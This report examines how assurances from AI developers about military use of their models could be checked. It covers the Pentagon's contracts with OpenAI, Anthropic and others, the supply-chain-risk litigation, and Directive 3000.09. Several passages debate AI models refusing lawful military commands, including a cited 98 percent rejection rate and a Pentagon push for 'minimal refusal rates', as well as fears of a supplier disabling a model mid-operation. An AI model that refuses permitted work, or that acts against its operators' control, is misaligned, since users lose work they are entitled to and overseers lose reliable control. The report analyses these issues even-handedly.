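# Verifying developer assurances for AI models used in military and weapons systems

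## What AI developers promise about military use and what checking a promise requires

Large language models are AI systems that answer questions and write text and computer code on request. Several of the companies that build them now supply them to armed forces. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, plan a fuel delivery or help choose what to bomb, so developers make promises about military use. They may promise that customers will not use a model for certain purposes, that the model will behave in certain ways, that the customer is running a particular version, or that the developer cannot interfere after delivery. An assurance here means a statement by a developer or a buyer that a model has a certain property or will be used only for certain purposes. Verification means checking an assurance with evidence that does not rest only on the word of the party that gave it.

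Most of the public information concerns the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration also calls the Department of War. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In May 2026 the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would put AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": the model developers OpenAI, Google, Reflection and SpaceX (which has merged with xAI), the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, and the chip maker NVIDIA. In July 2026 Senator Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the substance of these contracts beyond that phrase. In September The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,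 Contracts Reveal* (2026) gave some details of the 2025 contracts and their later amendments. The Intercept had sued for the documents and received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

### From developer to military user

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model shares the weights only with a few approved hosts, and customers send requests to computers that the developer or a host runs. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model.

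A closed model usually passes through several companies before a soldier uses it. The main obstacle to getting it there is the classified network, a government computer network for secret material that outsiders, including the developer, usually cannot reach. Fortune (2026) explained that Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud computing and the data-analysis company Palantir supplied the secure software platform. Palantir is the integrator, the company that builds a developer's model into a larger military system.

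That larger system is Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of it. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data; in 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with yellow boxes on a map or video feed. Analysts use a language model through a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. They can question it in ordinary English, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, or ask it for possible courses of action. A user can then pick a detected target, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel,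 and order the strike from the same screen.

Ownership along this chain is split. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military. They argue that because the armed forces mostly rent such technology, they have limited capacity to oversee the models and data inside it. Anthropic knows how Claude was built, Amazon and Palantir know what they have installed, and the military knows what it did with the output.

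Some projects use a model closer to the weapon. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was taking part, through two defence companies, in a Pentagon contest to build software for voice-controlled drone swarms. Two unnamed people familiar with the work said OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

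Open-weight models can reach military users by a much shorter path. Military buyers value them because they can run securely, offline and in customised form, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). A contractor can download the weights and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. In an early case, Scale AI adapted Meta's Llama for military planning and offered the result, Defense Llama, only inside government systems, as Maginative's *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* reported. Meta took part in that project, but a contractor has no technical need to involve the original developer, or even to tell it.

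### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person who launched the weapon does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

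Decision support is software that informs a human choice, for instance by ranking possible targets or matching weapons to them. Its output may feed a weapon, but the ICRC does not consider the system an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. By this test, Maven as CSIS describes it is decision support, because analysts review the labels and a user orders the strike. The distinction matters less than it may seem for the people under attack. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, compared the two kinds of system and pointed out that both change the part humans play in targeting. But most developers' promises concern autonomous weapons, and such promises do not restrict decision support.

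### Four kinds of assurance

The best-known promises are **limits on use**. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic sought limits on the first two, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". In the litigation that followed, a federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026 (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

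**Behaviour** covers what the model does in use, meaning how often it makes mistakes and which requests it refuses. A developer can present refusals as a safeguard, but a commander may see them as a defect. Defense One (2026) cited a paper, co-written by a vendor of alternative military models, in which agents built on the best-known language models rejected military commands about 98 percent of the time. The vendor stands to gain from a high figure. The Intercept found two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep refusals to a minimum. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such term.

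Every other assurance depends on knowing a model's **identity and version**, because a test of one version is weak evidence about another. Military users often run something different from the public product. Anthropic, for example, custom-built its Claude Gov models for national security customers. One model can also be replaced with another. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that such a swap is simple. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily", because of the work it takes to integrate software into classified systems. Both statements can be true if getting a model onto the network is slow but choosing among those already there is quick.

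**Limits on the developer's own access** address the buyer's worry that a supplier might watch operations or switch the model off during one. Anthropic told a court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its deployed models, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI promises to keep control of its safety stack (the filters, monitoring and access controls around the model) and to place security-cleared staff with the customer. A developer that truly cannot see into a classified network reassures the buyer but gives up its best means of checking whether the buyer respects the limits on use.

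Buyers also give assurances. The Pentagon affirmed to OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services under the agreement, and it accepted wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Much of what a developer tells the public about use therefore repeats what the buyer told it. OpenAI states that its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, OpenAI can verify the Pentagon's assurance, but everyone else must still rely on OpenAI's statement. The February 2026 contract amendment contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted that section in full before releasing the amendment to The Intercept.

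### Kinds of evidence

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that current AI commitments focus on self-verification, whereas military uses call for checks involving several parties. Five kinds of evidence could be used in such checks.

- **Documents**, such as contracts, policies and design papers, show what the parties agreed or intended, though not what happened afterwards.
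- **Audits** send an examiner with a right to records and interviews to compare practice with the rules.
- **Observation** means watching use as it happens or reading the logs it leaves, which requires access to the network.
- **Tests** put a model through set tasks and score the results; *ARMOR 2025* (2026), for instance, gives language models multiple-choice decisions based on military doctrine, and its creators caution that a high score is not evidence of "readiness for autonomous use".
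- **Technical proof** relies on cryptography and hardware, for example a hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, or an attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running.

Technical proof could in principle extend to weapons themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that would let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), treats this use as more speculative than the others it discusses.

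### One promise taken apart

Suppose a developer states, "Our model is not used in fully autonomous weapons." This statement contains at least five narrower claims, and different parties hold the evidence for them, so nobody can check it as it stands.

| Claim to check | Evidence that would bear on it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is running | Installation records, hashes of the weights, attestations | Integrator and cloud host; the developer has the original to compare |
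| Where it is running | Inventories of servers and devices | Cloud host and military |
| What its outputs feed | System designs, software interfaces, logs | Integrator and military |
| Whether a person selects the target | Operating procedures, operators' logs, timings | Military |
| Whose definition applies | Contract and policy texts | Both parties to the contract; the public only after disclosure |

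A single system can use different models. CSIS describes Claude as the model behind Maven's language functions, but Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said in March 2026 that his service would not use Claude in Maven. In June, the government disclosed in court filings that a version of xAI's Grok had run inside Maven during the war with Iran. A checker therefore needs to know the model, the military unit and the date, because an answer for Maven as a whole would be worth little.

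Much of OpenAI's case depends on where its models run. Its agreement covers cloud computers only, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the device itself. The cloud-only claim is useful because a check of where the weights are stored could refute it. But keeping a model in the cloud rules out less than OpenAI suggests. A model in a distant data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its radio link, but it could still send the drone target choices while the link works.

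The checker therefore has to trace how the model's output is used. In the drone contest, a model that only translates "search the northern ridge" into machine instructions does not select targets. But The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reported that later phases of the contest include finding and engaging targets. The integrator decides how the parts connect, so its design documents would show whether translation stays separate from those functions. The promise also covers only the developer's own model, so it could be true even if that model handles radio messages in a fully autonomous weapon while other software selects the targets. That other software need not be advanced. According to the ICRC, existing air-defence systems that count as autonomous generally follow simple rules.

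The developer may know very little about how militaries use its models. According to The Intercept, Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know.

The claim that a person selects the target is the hardest to check, even for someone with full access. A log can show that an operator clicked to approve a strike, but not how much thought the operator gave it. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That figure alone does not prove haste, since many teams work in parallel and planners may have picked some of the targets long before. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but the main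 measure it offers is productivity. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that targeting may now outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Relevant evidence would include how long operators spent on each target, what they looked at and how often they rejected the machine's suggestion. The military holds all of this evidence, and Warren asks in her letter how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information.

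Even complete records don't settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The ban's reach therefore depends on rules that the buyer partly writes, including a Pentagon directive with its own definition. A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating another definition. Its provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

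A commander might send a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a certain valley. The commander chooses the place and the type of target, and the drone chooses the vehicle. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the UN group's chair said that a system still falls under the draft definition if people set only a category of target and the system determines which objects within it to engage. The chair distinguished this from cases where the people planning the attack have themselves chosen a specific group, such as a particular formation. A developer whose model picked out the vehicles for that drone would have broken its promise on the chair's reading, but might not have on a literal reading of Amodei's wording, because a human was in the loop when the commander chose the valley.

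## What the contracts and usage policies say

Whether that drone would break a promise depends on the wording the parties agreed to, and outsiders have seen only part of it. The public record is mainly clauses OpenAI chose to post, redacted documents The Intercept obtained, and facts that emerged from Anthropic's lawsuits against the government.

### From the 2025 prototypes to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Under the contracts, which The Intercept obtained, the companies could receive test data and briefings on military missions and threats. In return they would report on their models' performance, join simulated crises and forecast the risks their products might create. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept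 that such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. All four contracts also mention refining models for "autonomous systems", but that phrase is weak evidence for her view because it could also refer to self-driving supply trucks.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that Anthropic's contract was an other transaction agreement. Such agreements are US government contracts, often for prototypes, that fall outside most standard procurement rules and leave the parties to write their own terms for disputes.

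Anthropic set its limits in a usage policy, which lists forbidden uses and which customers agree to. The best public account of that policy is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after both sides had filed evidence. The policy for Pentagon work was looser than the one for commercial customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Judge Lin called it "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not watch or block what the Pentagon did with Claude. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those limits were in force.

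Developers can also change their own policies. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025, according to The Intercept.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that demand general policy in the Department of War (2026) memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the buyer use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the developer.

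Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract terms. The memo mainly emphasized speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he ordered the creation of a board that meets monthly and has authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

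The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, then proposed a similar clause. According to Tillipman's March 2026 description, the draft would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the contractor's "discretionary policies". That wording would cover refusals that a developer had trained into a model as well as written restrictions.

If a contract allows "any lawful use" of a model, an outside checker has little to verify. The only question about a particular use is whether it was legal, and government lawyers answer that first.

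### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 2025, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's public *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* refers to "fully autonomous weapons" where the policy had "lethal autonomous warfare", and the two phrases may not cover the same systems.

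Michael wrote in a March memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Both descriptions could fit the same offer, because a company may see an exception on request as a concession, while a commander who has to call the company during an operation will see it as a veto.

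Michael's case against the company also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeals ruling by the news site Bot Mutiny. Media reports in the court file say the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The episode matters for verification because a developer that cannot see into a classified network has to ask its customers what they do with the model, and here the government treated asking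 as a sign of risk.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that these threats conflicted, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

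### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. One law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly to cover manipulation by "any person".

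Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the section 3252 case. She suspended the designation in March with a preliminary injunction and struck it down on August 27. Her order found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the statute. She also blocked the contractor ban and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. The government's whole written rationale was Michael's four-page memo. Michael first swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company gave sworn evidence that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future update might be "poisoned".

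The challenge under the 2018 law went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court heard argument on May 19 and ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25.

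Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. The definition, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He gave little weight to the absence of a kill switch because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law concerns subversion and deceit, and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

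The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026) predicted then, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed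 rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now, and the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

Under the majority's reading, a supplier's insistence on openly stated use restrictions can count as a supply chain risk, so suppliers that depend on government work have a strong reason not to propose them.

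### OpenAI's wording beside Anthropic's

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks hours after Hegseth denounced Anthropic on February 27. It added language on surveillance on March 2, after public criticism. OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The published wording only partly supports that claim.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work | OpenAI's contract with the March amendment |
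|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that the policy did not prohibit | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
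| Other decisions | No limit made public | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same authorities |
| Who interprets the limit first | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Anthropic's prohibitions do not depend on outside rules, although the public has not seen a definition of "mass". OpenAI's limits mostly refer to rules outside the contract, so changes to those rules could alter the limits. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", but this phrase comes from its commentary and does not appear in the clauses it has published. Those clauses give the date of only one Pentagon policy, the directive on autonomous weapons of January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing. The ban on independently directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. A directive is not a statute, so the board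 that Hegseth ordered in January might be able to waive parts of it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the language that freezes the rules.

The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint. The March amendment is stronger. It states that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial sellers.

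The words "consistent with applicable laws" could emphasise that the law already supports the ban, or they could limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement favours the second reading, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what the ban covers. The second sentence is some evidence against her view. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, the mention of purchased data would add nothing wherever the law lets agencies buy such data. But the sentence sets out what "the Department understands", so it may not help much if the department later changes its interpretation.

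Three examples show the effect of "intentionally." If an analyst buys phone location data and has the model reconstruct a named American's movements, the amendment's second sentence appears to prohibit it. If the analyst asks for a summary of intercepted foreign messages and the model produces profiles of the Americans who wrote some of them, the amendment may well allow it, because nobody set out to watch those Americans. A search for everyone in Texas whose purchases resemble those of a foreign smuggling ring is a harder case. The Pentagon could describe the aim as foreign intelligence, but the output would be a list of people in Texas.

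Tillipman warns that compliance may come to depend on how officials describe a task, regardless of its effect. She suggests defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring special handling when such results appear. Either change would also make the limit easier to check, because logs can record that a model produced a profile of an American but are poor evidence of what the analyst intended.

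The Pentagon has given an assurance that the National Security Agency will not use the service, but the two sentences that OpenAI quotes from the amendment do not mention the agency.

OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. Anthropic relied on its contract alone, whereas OpenAI runs a safety stack that might block a forbidden request before the model answers it. Tillipman agrees that this may be the most meaningful protection on offer. She also points out that the published text leaves unresolved whether the "all lawful purposes" clause overrides the safety stack if it blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that OpenAI may not have a firm contractual right to block lawful uses.

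### Google, xAI and the May 2026 agreements

Much less is known about the terms for other developers. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's and xAI's agreements for classified networks. The Google and xAI documents it already had lack the section on system oversight found in OpenAI's February contract. The agreements it was waiting for are the ones comparable to OpenAI's contract and may contain such a section, so this does not show that the two companies have weaker terms.

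The Pentagon's May announcement of eight agreements also leaves each contract's limits unclear, because its phrase "lawful operational use" could cover quite different terms. OpenAI was one of the eight, and it told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement still reflected all three red lines. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon in February to offer the same terms to every AI developer, but the public record does not show whether Google or xAI accepted them. Altman told his staff that he assumed xAI would say, "We'll do whatever you want", but he was guessing about a competitor, and his remark is not evidence of what xAI's contract contains.

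### What a developer can do about a breach

Suppose OpenAI learns in June that a military unit used its model in May to track an American journalist. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, explains what standard procurement rules would allow in such a dispute.

1. OpenAI objects, and the Pentagon replies that the use was lawful or was not intentional surveillance.
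2. OpenAI usually has to keep supplying the model while the dispute continues. The government, by contrast, can direct changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience.
3. OpenAI brings a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, which may take months or years to resolve.
4. If OpenAI wins, the usual remedy is money.

This process does not stop the unit in May. The journalist is not a party to the contract and may never hear of the dispute.

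The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements. If OpenAI has this kind of agreement, it would first have to check whether the agreement contains a dispute procedure. The parties may copy the standard procedure, write their own or leave it out, and they have rights to compensation or termination only if they negotiated them. If the model reached the unit through an integrator, the relevant limits may be in a separate commercial contract between OpenAI and the integrator, which the Pentagon never signed. Tillipman noted in March that OpenAI had not said which kind of contract it had. The papers released since then describe the February deal as an amendment to the July 2025 prototype contract, which suggests that it is an other transaction agreement, but the dispute terms are not public.

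When asked what would happen if the government broke the contract, OpenAI said it could terminate it. Termination comes too late to prevent the breach that prompts it, and the company may not learn of the breach until long afterwards. The company would also have to withdraw its model from every lawful task to object to one unlawful task.

The government might not accept a termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also suggests that the government might resist. Preventing misuse would take a control that applies beforehand, such as a technical block or a duty to ask permission. Anthropic proposed a form of the permission requirement when it offered to grant exceptions by telephone,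 which Michael cited as a security risk.

### The "minimal refusal rates" papers

The papers released in September 2026 also show how hard it can be to establish what a contract contains. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a document labelled "P00003", an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. The deliverables listed in the document include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version called P00003.

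It is unclear whether this term was agreed, because the Justice Department lawyer handling the case gave conflicting accounts of whether the document was the final contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked the lawyer, he or she confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without saying when.

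OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That statement covers only active contracts, but OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to such language. The February 27 contract has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

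The denials are specific and consistent, and they may well be true, but they come from the two parties whose agreement is in question. The papers show what the Pentagon wanted, because OpenAI says the request came from the department. Whether OpenAI accepted it is unclear, since the signature and the disputed words are on separate documents. A complete signed contract would resolve this, as would a hash of the final text printed on the signature page. Without something linking the signature to the text, even a government lawyer with access to the file could not reliably tell The Intercept which version was in force.

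### The argument over who should set limits

The Pentagon's case rests partly on democratic accountability. Voters elect a president, who appoints the people who run the armed forces, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The practical worry is that a commander may depend on a model that refuses a task or becomes unavailable mid-operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail.

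Some critics of military AI share the accountability concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that states, not private corporations, should decide on targeting and the guardrails on military use.

Developers reply that they know things about their models that a buyer may not. Amodei wrote to Michael that his proposals came from knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and did not question the Pentagon's military expertise. This is a good reason for a limit on autonomous weapons, and tests could support or undermine it as models improve. It is a weaker reason for the limit on surveillance, because a model that worked perfectly might make mass surveillance more harmful. For that limit, Anthropic relies on its view that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights and that the law has not caught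 up with AI. Elected legislators would normally settle such a question.

Anthropic also said in February that, to its knowledge, the two exceptions had never affected a government mission. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic could not see the missions. Still, the Pentagon did not present the dispute as being about a blocked operation. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning to use AI for it. If so, a contractual ban would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected to a supplier having the right to write and interpret the ban.

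The Pentagon could defend that principle by buying from another company, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The principle does not explain why Hegseth also tried to stop every military contractor from doing business with Anthropic. Tillipman thinks neither side should settle these questions through procurement, since a contract binds only its signatories, who can rewrite it in private. OpenAI amended its surveillance terms within days of signing, and the public learned of the change from Altman's social media posts.

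## United States rules for military AI and what government auditors found

A contract binds only its parties, but the Pentagon's own rules apply whichever company supplies a model. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends on these rules, because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The rules require a good deal of evidence, but Pentagon officials produce most of it, for other Pentagon officials.

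### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the first version in November 2012, and the version in force at the start of 2026 dates from January 25, 2023. It assigns duties to the armed services, commands and defence agencies, so a company has duties under it only if a contract passes them on. It also contains no outright bans, and Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that it does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

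Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A commander who sends a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle in a valley has therefore launched an autonomous weapon. The chair of the UN expert group reads the group's draft definition the same way.

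The word "intended" makes the classification hard to check. Suppose a drone's software can pick its own targets, but the Army intends to use the drone only against targets that an operator has chosen. The drone counts as semi-autonomous, but an inspector could not tell this from examining the drone alone. The inspector would also need the operating procedures, the training materials and evidence that soldiers follow them. The directive also relies on procedure for some homing missiles, which can count as semi-autonomous even if they find their targets after launch, provided the operators' tactics make it likely that only their chosen targets will be in the missile's view.

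The directive's central requirement concerns a weapon's design, which must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about using force. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each target of an autonomous weapon. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when the weapon operates and what kind of vehicle it attacks. This weakens OpenAI's red line, because if the Pentagon approved an autonomous weapon under the directive, it could argue that no policy required human control over the weapon's choice of targets and that it could therefore use OpenAI's model to direct the weapon. To object, OpenAI would need to point to another law or policy that requires such control.

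The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapon systems. The last exclusion matters most for language models because it probably covers much decision support. Software that cues targets to an operator falls under the directive when it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but may not when it is used in a headquarters to inform a planner who then orders an aircraft to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present definition, a military service could use a model to recommend targets without having to meet the directive's testing rules.

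### Testing and senior review

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through "verification and validation", an engineering term for checking that a system meets its specification and does the job its users need. It does not require an outside checker. The testing rules apply however a service buys the weapon, so a prototype bought through an "other transaction" agreement is not exempt. The process has roughly four steps.

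1. Engineers check the hardware and software, including through repeated simulated cyberattacks. If the weapon uses AI, they must show that the AI is robust enough to meet the design requirements.
2. Testers run the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
3. They confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its autonomy algorithms with new data.
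4. After the first round of operational tests, the service collects data from the system and retests any changes, to make sure that critical safety features still work.

The fourth step is relevant to promises about a model's version. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour partly through "operating states", which for a drone might be searching, tracking and attacking. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. This suits software with a fixed list of states better than it suits a language model, because an update could change how the model interprets an order without adding a state or altering the permitted moves between states. Such an update would still need "appropriate" testing, but officials would have to decide how much.

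The directive also does not specify an acceptable error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and makes senior officials responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds. A buyer would therefore learn little about a product's error rate from a company's claim that it complies with Directive 3000.09.

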